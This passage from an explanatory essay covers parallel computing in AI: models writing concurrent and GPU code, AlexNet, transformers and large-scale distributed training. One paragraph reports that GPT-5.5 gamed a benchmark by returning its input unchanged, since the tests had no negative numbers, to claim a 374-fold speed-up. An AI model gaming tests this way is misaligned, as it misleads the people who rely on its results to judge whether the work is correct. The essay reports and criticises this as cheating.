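for i = 1 to n:  a[i] = a[i-1] + b[i]
for i = 1 to n:  a[k[i]] = b[i]
```

In the first loop, no step needs another's result, so a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) can put the steps in any order. In the second, each step needs the result of the one before. A better method can compute these running totals in far fewer successive steps, but the compiler would have to recognise that the loop is computing running totals. The third loop is safe to run in parallel if the list `k` contains no position twice, which often can't be known until the program runs. A compiler that cannot prove a loop safe has to leave it serial. Lee reported in 2006 that many researchers thought automatic methods were close to their limit and found only modest parallelism, and Sutter told his readers not to expect much from them.

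### Language models that write parallel code

Since then, language models have learned to write programs, including parallel ones. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, gave 23 models 115 small problems in concurrent Java, 43 of them from a textbook and the rest variations on these. They checked the answers with a model checker, a tool that, unlike Lee's nightly tests, can work through the possible interleavings one by one, up to a set limit.

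GPT-5, the best model, wrote a passing program for 77% of the problems on its first attempt and for 91% within three attempts. Claude Opus 4.1's rates were 68% and 79%. Six of GPT-5's first attempts had races and two had deadlocks. Some models wrote thread-safe code but started only one thread, which avoids races but does not meet the researchers' requirements.

These scores are approximate. The researchers read 115 of the programs that had passed and found nine that were wrong, while some failures came from the checker running out of resources. The models tested are also well behind the best of late 2026, so current ones may do better. The small size of the tests is a more serious limit. The researchers used few threads because the number of states to check grows explosively as threads are added, so the result is little evidence of how models would handle a program as large as Ptolemy II.

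Fast GPU code is easier to measure, but the measurements have been unreliable. KernelBench, a set of 250 GPU programming problems, compares the speed of a model's kernels with that of PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found that GPT-5.5's kernels ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the usual rules and 0.88 times as fast under stricter ones. Most of the drop came from turning on a faster arithmetic mode in PyTorch, which takes one line of code and is off in the usual comparison.

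The rest came from cheating. One problem asks for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard tests contain no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged and scored a 374-fold speed-up. An average can hide such outliers or be inflated by them. In a comparison in *LLM4LLM* (2026), the KernelBlaster system has an average speed-up of 10.2 by the ordinary mean but 2.6 by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very large results.

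Zhang and colleagues gave each model five separate attempts at a problem but didn't let it run the code and improve it. Agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools, can compile a kernel, time it and try again. In *D2K-Bench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let agents take up to 350 turns on each of 26 GPU tasks. The agents did each task once on their own and once with a written explanation of how experts had designed their versions, but without the experts' code. For GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the explanations made the finished kernels about 47% faster on average.

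One of these tasks involves repeatedly updating a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers. The expert's solution works on smaller square matrices for several steps at a time and returns to the large one only occasionally. Part of what the agents lacked was therefore a better mathematical idea, which is closer to what Allen and Greaves meant by missing software than a race condition or a deadlock is. The agents also had trouble implementing the designs, and left parts out even when given the explanations.

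Agents have made some progress on the problem that compilers failed to solve. In *KernelShift*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave agents plain serial loops and asked for fast versions that used a processor's instructions for handling several numbers at once. With every automatic optimisation switched on, the compiler's code reached 3.5% to 47% of the speed of expert code, depending on the collection of kernels. The best agents' code beat general-purpose libraries by up to 2.74 times, but reached only 70% of the speed of kernels hand-tuned by the chip designer Arm. When the agents used Arm's newest matrix instructions, their code was far slower than the experts'.

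The rules forbade threads, so all of this parallelism was inside a single core, and the loops did standard jobs that people already knew how to run in parallel. Turning an arbitrary program into a parallel one is much harder. But this kind of work is still useful in practice, and AI developers have used language models to rewrite kernels in their own production systems. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is an early example.

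The largest speed-up comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, described in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to speed the program up as much as it can without breaking any of the tests for correct results. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the 52-times figure should not be taken as a speed-up for real training, because it depends on how slow the starting code was. The figure also includes every kind of improvement, not only better use of parallel hardware. Comparing models on the same task is more informative, and shows a very large gain in under a year.

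Anthropic also reports that people have become the bottleneck, because Claude writes code faster than they can review it. This is a particular worry for code with threads and locks, since even expert reviewers with plenty of time approved Lee's flawed code in 2000.

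## AlexNet and the transformer: neural networks that fit parallel chips

AI researchers began using thousands of processors at once without solving the general problem of threads. They did this with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Most of a network's work is multiplication and addition, and it can be split into pieces that do not need one another's results.

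### A small layer in numbers

A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Suppose a layer has three inputs and two units, A and B, each with one weight per input. A's weights are 1, 0 and 2, and B's are −1, 2 and −1. If the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, A computes 2×1 + 1×0 + 3×2 = 8, and B computes 2×(−1) + 1×2 + 3×(−1) = −3.

Developers usually put many examples through a layer together. If another example has the inputs 0, 4 and 1, a single matrix multiplication covers both:

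```
  inputs       weights      outputs
 [ 2 1 3 ]     [ 1 -1 ]     [ 8 -3 ]
 [ 0 4 1 ]  x  [ 0  2 ]  =  [ 2  7 ]
               [ 2 -1 ]
```

Each row of inputs is one example, and each column of weights belongs to one unit. The layer then applies a simple non-linear function to every output, for example replacing negative numbers with zero. Without that step, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer.

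Four processors could compute the four outputs at the same time without a race, because each would write its result to a different location. Real layers offer much more parallel work. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 units has about 45 million weights. For 192 examples, it produces 2.1 million outputs, each the sum of 4,096 products.

Some steps still have to wait for others. Each layer needs the outputs of the layer before it, and each training update needs the weights produced by the previous update. To make an update, a program measures the error in the network's outputs, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed (backpropagation), and changes all the weights slightly. Training takes far more updates than the network has layers, and they must run in order, but each update includes an enormous amount of arithmetic that can run in parallel.

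### How a GPU runs the arithmetic

A program for a GPU often starts millions of threads. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, the chip runs them in groups of 32, called warps, and all the threads in a warp carry out the same instruction at the same time on different data. If half the threads follow one branch and half another, the chip runs each branch in turn with the other threads switched off. Two branches of equal length then take twice as long as one. Matrix multiplication involves almost no branching, so the threads stay busy.

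Programmers also have to group the threads into blocks that can run in any order, so with some exceptions, no block may depend on another's result. This lets the same program run on a small GPU or a large one, but it rules out many programs. Threads within a block share memory and sometimes have to wait for each other, so someone writing a kernel can still make the mistakes that Lee described.

Most AI researchers never write a kernel. In PyTorch, the layer above takes one line:

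```
y = torch.relu(x @ W)
```

Here `@` means matrix multiplication and `relu` is the function that turned −3 into 0. The library picks kernels that specialists have already written, and those kernels divide the work among threads. With what NVIDIA calls tile programming, kernel authors can now describe operations on whole blocks of numbers and let the compiler assign the work to threads. These tools don't help with a program that cannot be expressed as operations on blocks of numbers.

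### The hundred-step argument

In 1982, long before anyone trained a network on a graphics card, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that the brain must work massively in parallel. A person can recognise an object or understand a word in half a second, which they calculated is only enough time for about a hundred successive steps. The similar calculation from Hall's figures gives fifty steps because it is based on slower neurons.

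According to *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, the best AI programs for the same tasks took millions of steps, so the brain could not be running anything like them. In a few milliseconds, one neuron can also send another only a few bits, too little to pass on a complicated structure. The knowledge must therefore be in the connections, which is why researchers called models based on this idea "connectionist".

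The argument doesn't establish which parallel program the brain runs. It also depends on neurons being slow. A processor that carries out billions of steps a second has no hundred-step limit, so a machine might do the same task serially. The brain may use parallel methods because its neurons are slow, not because recognising a face requires them.

### From graphics cards to AlexNet

Neural network researchers had much of the software they needed decades before they had affordable hardware to run it. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, appeared in 1982, and researchers trained them with backpropagation in 1989. Yet deep (many-layered) neural networks were widely accepted only about three decades after most of their components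 existed. Hooker blames the delay largely on ordinary processors, which had to move data through a narrow channel to memory and were badly suited to large matrix multiplications.

She also argues that the specialized parallel machines of the 1980s favoured logic programming, citing Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the Connection Machine. The Connection Machine is a doubtful example, since it worked much like a GPU. She argues more convincingly that research machines had too few buyers to pay for further development, whereas video games created a large market for GPUs.

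The speed-up from those GPUs was large. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained deep belief networks, an early kind of multi-layer network that learns from unlabelled data. A common way to parallelise learning gives each processor a share of the examples and combines the results, but here each update depended on the previous ones. Raina and colleagues divided up the arithmetic inside each update instead. They compared a graphics card with 240 cores with an ordinary dual-core processor on a million examples:

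| Layer size (inputs × units) | Dual-core processor | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

The speed-up was greater for larger layers, as expected from Gustafson's law. For the last layer in the table, the time fell from about 35 hours to 29 minutes. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the ordinary processor used a highly optimised library for matrix arithmetic.

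The graphics card was fast only if the data were already on it. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that time went to arithmetic, and the rest went to copying the numbers to and from the card. Raina and colleagues therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches.

They also adapted sparse coding to the chip. This learning method describes an image as a mixture of a few patterns from a large stock. In their version, each thread finds the best amount of one pattern, assuming the others stay fixed. The program then moves all the amounts toward these values together, but only as far as the error keeps falling. This ran 5 to 15 times faster than existing code did on a dual-core processor. But both the algorithm and the chip differed, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

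In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The usual measure was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right category was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. A single network without that extra training had an error of 18.2%, still far below the runner-up's.

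Each network was trained for five to six days on two gaming cards, going through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. With 128 photographs per update, that is roughly 840,000 sequential updates, each taking a little over half a second. If the speed-ups that Raina and colleagues measured had applied, a dual-core processor would have taken between two months and more than a year. This estimate is crude because the network and the cards were different, but it suggests why few people had tried.

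The hardware affected what AlexNet learned. The network was too big for one graphics card's memory, so Krizhevsky and his colleagues split it over two and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. Although nobody had planned it, in every run one half came to detect mostly colours and the other mostly patterns regardless of colour.

Besides faster chips, AlexNet needed 1.2 million labelled photographs and better training methods, including dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout roughly doubled the number of updates needed, so it was practical only with fast hardware. Krizhevsky and his colleagues reported that their results had improved whenever they made the network larger and trained it longer.

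AlexNet has eight layers of weights. If each layer counts as one round of neural activity, it recognises a photograph in eight steps, well within Feldman and Ballard's limit of a hundred. This shows that a short chain of highly parallel steps can be enough for this kind of recognition, though not that the brain uses the same method.

Researchers could also get more computing power by connecting many ordinary machines. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* distinguishes this "scaling out" from "scaling up" with GPUs. Hooker illustrates the difference with a 2012 Google paper that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to classify cats, and a 2013 paper that, by her count, solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

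### Recurrent networks and the transformer

Text was harder to process in parallel than photographs. Until 2017, the leading translation programs used mostly recurrent networks, which go through a sentence word by word and keep a running summary, the hidden state. If *x*ₜ is the word at position *t*, the new state is

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ).

In "The dog that chased the cat slept", the network cannot compute the state for "slept" until it has computed the six states before it. A sentence of *n* words therefore needs *n* successive steps. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the backward pass in training must also go one step at a time. Researchers could process many sentences at once, but with long sentences they soon ran out of memory.

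A better method can parallelise the running-totals loop because additions can be regrouped. An ordinary recurrent network has a similar loop, but it applies a non-linear function at every step, and there is no general way to regroup those steps.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and called the new design the transformer. It relies on attention, an operation that lets each position in a text draw on the others. For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query for "slept" by the key of each word in the sentence and adds up the products, which gives one score per word. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The new representation of "slept" is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares, and a trained network might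 give "dog" a large share. For a whole text, the calculation is

softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*,

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are matrices of all the queries, keys and values, and *d*ₖ is the length of a key. Dividing by √*d*ₖ stops the scores from growing too large when the keys are long.

Each word's new representation doesn't depend on the other new representations, so a GPU can compute them all at once, mostly by matrix multiplication. The formula ignores word order, so the transformer adds numbers encoding each word's position to that word's representation.

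Attention pays for this with more arithmetic on long texts, because it compares every pair of words. Vaswani and colleagues give the work in one attention layer as proportional to *n*²*d*, and in one recurrent layer as proportional to *nd*², where *d* is the number of values that represent a word. Their smaller model had *d* = 512. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

| Words (*n*) | Attention: operations | Attention: successive steps | Recurrence: operations | Recurrence: successive steps |
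|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 million | fixed number | 13 million | 50 |
| 512 | 134 million | fixed number | 134 million | 512 |
| 5,000 | 12.8 billion | fixed number | 1.3 billion | 5,000 |

For a sentence, attention takes less arithmetic and fewer sequential steps than a recurrent layer. For 5,000 words, it takes about ten times as much arithmetic as the recurrent layer, but a parallel chip may still finish it sooner. The "fixed number" of steps counts a whole matrix multiplication as one step. Adding up the products inside it takes about one more step each time the text doubles in length.

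During training the correct text is already known, so the transformer can learn to predict every word at the same time, with a mask that hides the later words from each position. When it writes new text, the later words don't exist yet, so it has to produce the output one piece at a time.

Vaswani and colleagues used eight GPUs to train their smaller model in 12 hours and their larger one in three and a half days. On English-to-German translation, the larger model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a combination of several models.

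### Whether parallel methods suit intelligence or just suited the chips

Neural networks may have won because they are well suited to thinking, or because GPUs happened to be cheap and fast at matrix multiplication. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example of an idea that may have lost this way is the capsule network, a computer vision design meant to track how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, which are optimised for other operations. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so nobody is likely to build one for an unproven idea.

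Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Nobody has shown that capsule networks would have succeeded on chips designed for them. In 2020 she suspected that adding more weights was bringing diminishing returns, noting that nearly doubling the size of one vision network had raised its accuracy only from 78.8% to 80%. Language models have since improved greatly with more computing power, so her doubts about larger networks now look weaker than her account of earlier networks.

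The transformer is a better test because competing networks also suited the chips. ByteNet and ConvS2S were convolutional networks that processed all the words of a sentence in parallel. "Attention Is All You Need" reports scores of 23.8 and 25.2 for them on English-to-German translation, and 27.3 for even the smaller transformer. Parallelism alone therefore does not explain the result. Attention also connects any two words directly. A convolutional network needs more operations to connect distant words, and a recurrent network has to carry information through every word between them. Attention's shorter paths make relations between distant words easier to learn on any chip.

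The comparison with recurrent networks is less clear. Google's recurrent translation system scored 24.6 with about the same estimated training compute as the larger transformer, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. But Vaswani and colleagues calculated these totals from the training time, the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each GPU. Eight chips running at 9.5 trillion operations a second for three and a half days give their figure for the transformer. If a recurrent network left much of a chip idle, its total would include operations it never carried out. The result shows which design made better use of GPU time, but not which would learn more from the same number of operations.

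Sutton (2019), a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, seems to offer a competing explanation in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have outperformed methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen identifies search and learning as the winning methods. If Sutton is right, Allen and Greaves were wrong to expect that researchers would first need a theory of cognition.

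Sutton's argument is more compatible with Hooker's than it first appears. It explains why methods that scale tend to win, but which methods can scale depends on the hardware. After about 2003, most of the additional computation came from more processors, so a method had to run in parallel to benefit from it. If single processors had kept doubling in speed instead, recurrent networks could have used the extra computation too.

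*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design as well as adapt to it. Once neural networks had proved profitable, Google and others built chips specifically for matrix multiplication, so today's close fit between networks and chips is partly a result of the networks' success. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lock researchers into transformers at the expense of text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. Text diffusion is an imperfect example, since its models usually contain transformers and do the same kind of arithmetic.

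For vision, both explanations are probably right. The hundred-step argument gives an independent reason to think that recognising an object can be highly parallel, and GPUs made it practical to test this. The case is weaker for language, because people hear a sentence one word after another, and nothing in the brain's timing suggests that a system should process thousands of words at once. The transformer's parallel training seems to have more to do with the chips, though attention has advantages of its own.

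Most language models in 2026 are still transformers, although the companies with the strongest models publish little about their designs. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish more. Many use a "mixture of experts", in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the model can have more weights without needing proportionally more arithmetic. Some have also brought back recurrence. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, replaces most of its attention layers with recurrent ones. These layers omit the non-linear function between one state and the next, so the steps can be regrouped and the layers trained in parallel. The return of recurrence suggests that older recurrent networks lost to transformers partly because they ran serially, and not because keeping a running summary was a bad idea.

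## Training one model on thousands of chips: Llama 3 and after

Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained AlexNet on two gaming GPUs. Twelve years later, Meta trained a single language model on up to 16,384 GPUs and explained how in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The largest Llama 3 model is a transformer with 126 layers and 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights fill 810 GB. Each GPU had 80 GB of memory, less than a tenth of that. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would have taken one of these GPUs about 3,000 years.

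### Four ways to divide the work

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most of the training, Meta updated the weights after each batch of about 16 million tokens. Its engineers divided the work on each batch in four ways at once.

Data parallelism splits each batch of texts among several copies of the model. Each copy calculates a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The copies then add up their gradients so that they all make the same update. In this operation, called an all-reduce, every GPU contributes its numbers and receives the totals. With an efficient method, each GPU receives only about two numbers for each one it contributes, however many GPUs take part. To save memory, Meta also had each copy store a different part of the weights and fetch the rest when needed.

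Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer across GPUs. In the earlier matrix multiplication example, unit A computed 2×1 + 1×0 + 3×2 = 8. One GPU could handle the first two inputs and get 2, while another handled the third and got 6. They must add these results before the layer can apply its non-linear function. GPUs that share a layer this way therefore have to communicate in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

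Pipeline parallelism splits the stack of layers. One group of GPUs holds the first few layers, the next group holds the next few, and so on. The groups exchange relatively little, since each token needs only a list of 16,384 numbers passed on in Llama 3. The problem is waiting. If a whole batch went through 16 groups together, 15 of them would be idle at any moment. Engineers therefore cut the batch into micro-batches that follow one another, like cars on an assembly line. With *p* groups and *m* micro-batches, the idle share of the time in a simple schedule is

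(*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *m*).

With 16 groups and 16 micro-batches, each group is idle 48% of the time. Meta reduced this idle time by giving each group several separate blocks of layers, so a micro-batch passes through every group more than once. With eight blocks per group, it would fall to about 10%.

Context parallelism splits a single long text across GPUs. Attention compares each token with the earlier ones, so the GPUs have to exchange the keys and values for their parts of the text. Later parts take more work because each token is compared with more earlier ones. To balance the work, Meta cut each text into twice as many pieces as there were GPUs and gave each GPU one early piece and one late piece.

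Meta arranged the four methods according to how much delay each could tolerate. Tensor parallelism stayed within a server, where eight GPUs have fast direct connections, and data parallelism covered the longest distances. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's later, larger cluster, a message to another building took 30 times as long as one within a rack.

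Meta used three main configurations for the 405-billion-weight model:

| GPUs | Tensor | Context | Pipeline | Data | Tokens per text | Trillion operations per second, per GPU | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

The four numbers in the middle of each row multiply to give the number of GPUs. In the second row, for example, 8 × 1 × 16 × 128 = 16,384.

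### One training step

In that second configuration, Meta had 128 copies of the model, each spread over 16 groups of eight GPUs. If each micro-batch was a single text, a step went roughly like this:

1. Each copy receives 16 texts of 8,192 tokens.
2. Its first group runs one text through a block of layers, adding up partial results within each layer. It sends the output to the second group and starts on the next text.
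3. When a text has passed through all the layers, the last group compares the prediction for every token with the token that actually came next, and calculates the error.
4. Backpropagation then runs through the groups in reverse order. Each group works out the gradient for its own weights and adds up the gradients from all 16 texts.
5. GPUs that hold the same part of the model in different copies add up their gradients, partly while other calculations are still running.
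6. Each GPU updates its share of the weights, and the next step begins.

The batch size and the speed of the GPUs imply that a step took about six seconds. The engineers decided in advance what each GPU would do and when it would communicate, so there was little room for the unpredictable interleavings that made the threads Lee described hard to program.

### Keeping the chips busy

Llama 3's GPUs ran at 38% to 43% of their peak speed, counting only the arithmetic that the model needs. They lost most of the rest waiting for data, for other GPUs or for the next micro-batch. When Meta doubled the number of GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384 without enlarging the batch, training ran 1.86 times as fast. Each copy of the model then had half as many texts to process, which made it harder to keep the GPUs busy.

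Other groups have found similar losses. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers trained Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, on 32 to 4,096 GPUs of a supercomputer. With the size of the job fixed, efficiency at the largest scale was about 80%, so using 128 times as many GPUs made training about 102 times as fast. The engineers mostly blamed communication between GPUs. If the whole loss had come from serial work instead, that work would have taken only 0.2% of the time on 32 GPUs, by Amdahl's law, but even that would limit training to about 500 times its speed on 32 GPUs, however many were added. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) kept about 90% efficiency when they went from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles on another supercomputer.

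A GPU with a higher peak speed can train faster even when it runs at a lower share of that peak. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% in steady running and 18% once slow restarts are included, about half of Llama 3's share. But the GPUs used have a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, and 21% of that is about 470 trillion, more than each of Meta's GPUs achieved. Faster chips are harder to keep supplied with data. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a higher share, 55.2%, from ByteDance for a model with 175 billion weights on 12,288 GPUs.

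Developers can also train a model with fewer chips by reducing the arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 2,048 GPUs. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the largest Llama 3, and Zhao and colleagues claim comparable or better performance for models of this kind. Such models allow a fifth way of dividing the work, expert parallelism, which puts different sub-networks on different GPUs. The GPUs must then send each token's numbers to the sub-networks that will process it and get the results back.

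### Failures and recovery

During 54 days of training, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for jobs such as updating software. The other 419 came about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 and GPU memory caused 72, while software bugs caused 54 and network switches or cables 35. By these counts, GPU problems of all kinds made up 64% of the unexpected interruptions. (The report's text gives 58.7%, which does not fit the counts in its own table.)

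One failed GPU could stop all the others, because every step needs every GPU's gradient. Meta's software regularly saved the training state in checkpoints. After a failure, it restarted the job from the latest checkpoint and repeated the lost work. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and more than 90% of the time went to useful training.

Some faults do not stop the job. One slow GPU can hold up thousands of others, and the delay looks like a network problem, so Meta wrote tools to find the slow GPU. Higher midday temperatures changed training speed by 1% to 2%. A chip can also return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

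Google dealt with both kinds of problem when it trained the models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It used several "pods", each with 8,960 of its own TPU chips, spread over more than one data centre. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each time, the system dropped the affected part and carried on with the rest, losing tens of seconds instead of the ten minutes or more it would have spent waiting for replacement machines. It ran at about 97% of normal speed until the missing part returned. When a step produced suspicious numbers, the system repeated it and compared the results chip by chip. It repeated 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault, which is about one in 6,700 of all steps.

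The chips spent 93.4% of the Gemini 2.5 run computing. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives 97% on a similar measure for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. But about 4.5% of the steps computed for Gemini 2.5 were repeats or went back to an earlier state because engineers were fixing problems with the model, so new training took up about 89% of the time.

### Above 100,000 GPUs

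Meta later found that restarting everything after each failure took too much time. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a restart took up to ten minutes at that scale. They expected a failure every 18 minutes, which left as little as eight minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

Their alternative treats each copy of the model as a separate unit. If a GPU fails, only its copy has to restart, and it then has to catch up while the others keep training. Suppose the healthy copies are working on step 100. In Salpekar and colleagues' method, the returning copy fetches the weights from the end of step 99. It processes no text for step 100, so when the copies add up their gradients, it contributes zeros. It receives the same total as the others, makes the same update and starts step 101 with the same weights.

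They tested this once, briefly, on about 98,000 GPUs in four buildings, divided into 12 copies of a model with several trillion weights. They stopped one copy on purpose, and its failure and later return together interrupted training for about three minutes. In an 18-minute cycle, all 12 copies would run for eight minutes, 11 would run for seven, and none would run for the other three, or 80% of full capacity.

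The improvement from 44% to 80% depends heavily on the 18-minute figure. In a regular job with about 32,000 GPUs, Meta saw 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, fewer than the 3.8 or so implied by the Llama 3 figures. With eight GPUs per server, the lower rate would give 98,000 GPUs a failure about every 50 minutes. The old method would then reach about 80% and the new one about 93%. Salpekar and colleagues also tested whether losing copies harms the trained model and saw no lasting difference, but they could run this test only on 256 GPUs.

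Failures of this kind are still a research problem. The 2026 survey *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* reports that a single slow or failed machine can easily stall a whole operation, and that engineers need better ways to repair one part without restarting or delaying the rest.

### The critical batch size

Adding copies of the model helps only if each batch has enough text to give every copy some to process. Meta's final batches contained 2,048 texts, so at one text per copy it could have used at most 2,048 copies. Engineers can make the batch bigger, but past a certain point this does little to improve training.

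A gradient is an estimate from a sample of texts, much like an opinion poll. Enlarging a small sample makes the estimate much more accurate, while enlarging a big one makes hardly any difference. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula that other researchers proposed in 2018. If *b* is the batch size, the improvement from one step is

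Δ*L* = Δ*L*ₘₐₓ / (1 + *b*ₙₒᵢₛₑ/*b*),

where Δ*L*ₘₐₓ is the improvement from an infinitely large batch and *b*ₙₒᵢₛₑ measures how much the texts' gradients disagree. In this formula, *b*ₙₒᵢₛₑ is also the critical batch size, around which bigger batches start to bring diminishing returns:

| Batch size, as a multiple of the critical size | Improvement per step, as a share of the maximum | The same after doubling the batch |
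|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 91% | 95% |

Doubling the batch size and the number of GPUs almost halves the number of training steps needed when the batch is small, but barely reduces it when the batch is already very large.

The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because finding the remaining errors takes more examples. Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens for stability, then raised them to 8 million and later 16 million for efficiency. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an estimate from earlier experiments, in which the critical size is 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens for a model trained on *D* tokens. Llama 3's number of weights and total arithmetic imply about 15.6 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives a critical size of 36 million. That would have left Meta room for larger batches,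 but Llama 3's training run was a hundred times longer than the longest runs for which the paper used the formula.

The estimate is also rough at smaller sizes. For 10.4 billion training tokens, it gives a batch size of 1.2 million tokens, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found almost no loss of quality with batches of up to 2 million.

### Data movement and the shortest possible run

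Spreading a calculation over more GPUs also means that each one does less arithmetic for every number it fetches. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes *n*³ multiplications but moves only about 3*n*² numbers, so halving *n* cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that, with 8-bit numbers, the type of GPU Meta used spends part of its time waiting for its own memory if the matrices have fewer than about 900 rows. The network between GPUs causes a similar problem.

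Low-communication training is meant to reduce the load on the network. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each copy of the model makes hundreds of updates on its own before the copies combine their changes. This reduced communication about 500-fold in early tests, but the models were at most a thousandth of Llama 3's size. The method makes training across distant data centres easier, but each copy must still make its own updates one after another.

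Those successive updates set a minimum time for training, however many GPUs a company buys. With Meta's batch sizes, 15.6 trillion tokens take about 1.1 million steps. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, each layer needs at least two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and none can start before the one before it has finished. They allow 9 microseconds for each, covering both the GPU's own delay and the network's. The shortest possible step for Llama 3 is therefore

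4 × 126 layers × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.5 milliseconds,

and 1.1 million such steps take about 83 minutes. At the speed Meta measured on 16,384 GPUs, the arithmetic takes about 67 days, so the run was more than a thousand times longer than this minimum. Reaching 83 minutes would take about 19 million GPUs even if they all stayed as busy as Meta's did. They could not, because each would have too little to do at a time. A real transformer also has more successive operations in each layer than the simplified model does.

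The same calculation can be reversed to find a limit on model size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training. At 3.6 milliseconds a step, three months allows about 2.2 billion steps, enough to train a model with about 430 trillion weights. The training would take about 2 × 10³¹ operations, around 500,000 times as many as Llama 3. They expect data movement to become a serious problem much earlier, at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, beyond which adding GPUs would bring clearly less than a proportional gain.

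Both limits are very uncertain. If the critical batch size grows faster with training compute than the calculations assume, as one set of DeepSeek experiments suggested, the point where efficiency starts to drop moves from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations. Making models wider instead of deeper would also help, because GPUs can split up the work within a layer but must process the layers in order. The calculations are too optimistic because they ignore hardware failures. Money may also run out first. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

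### A solution for one kind of work

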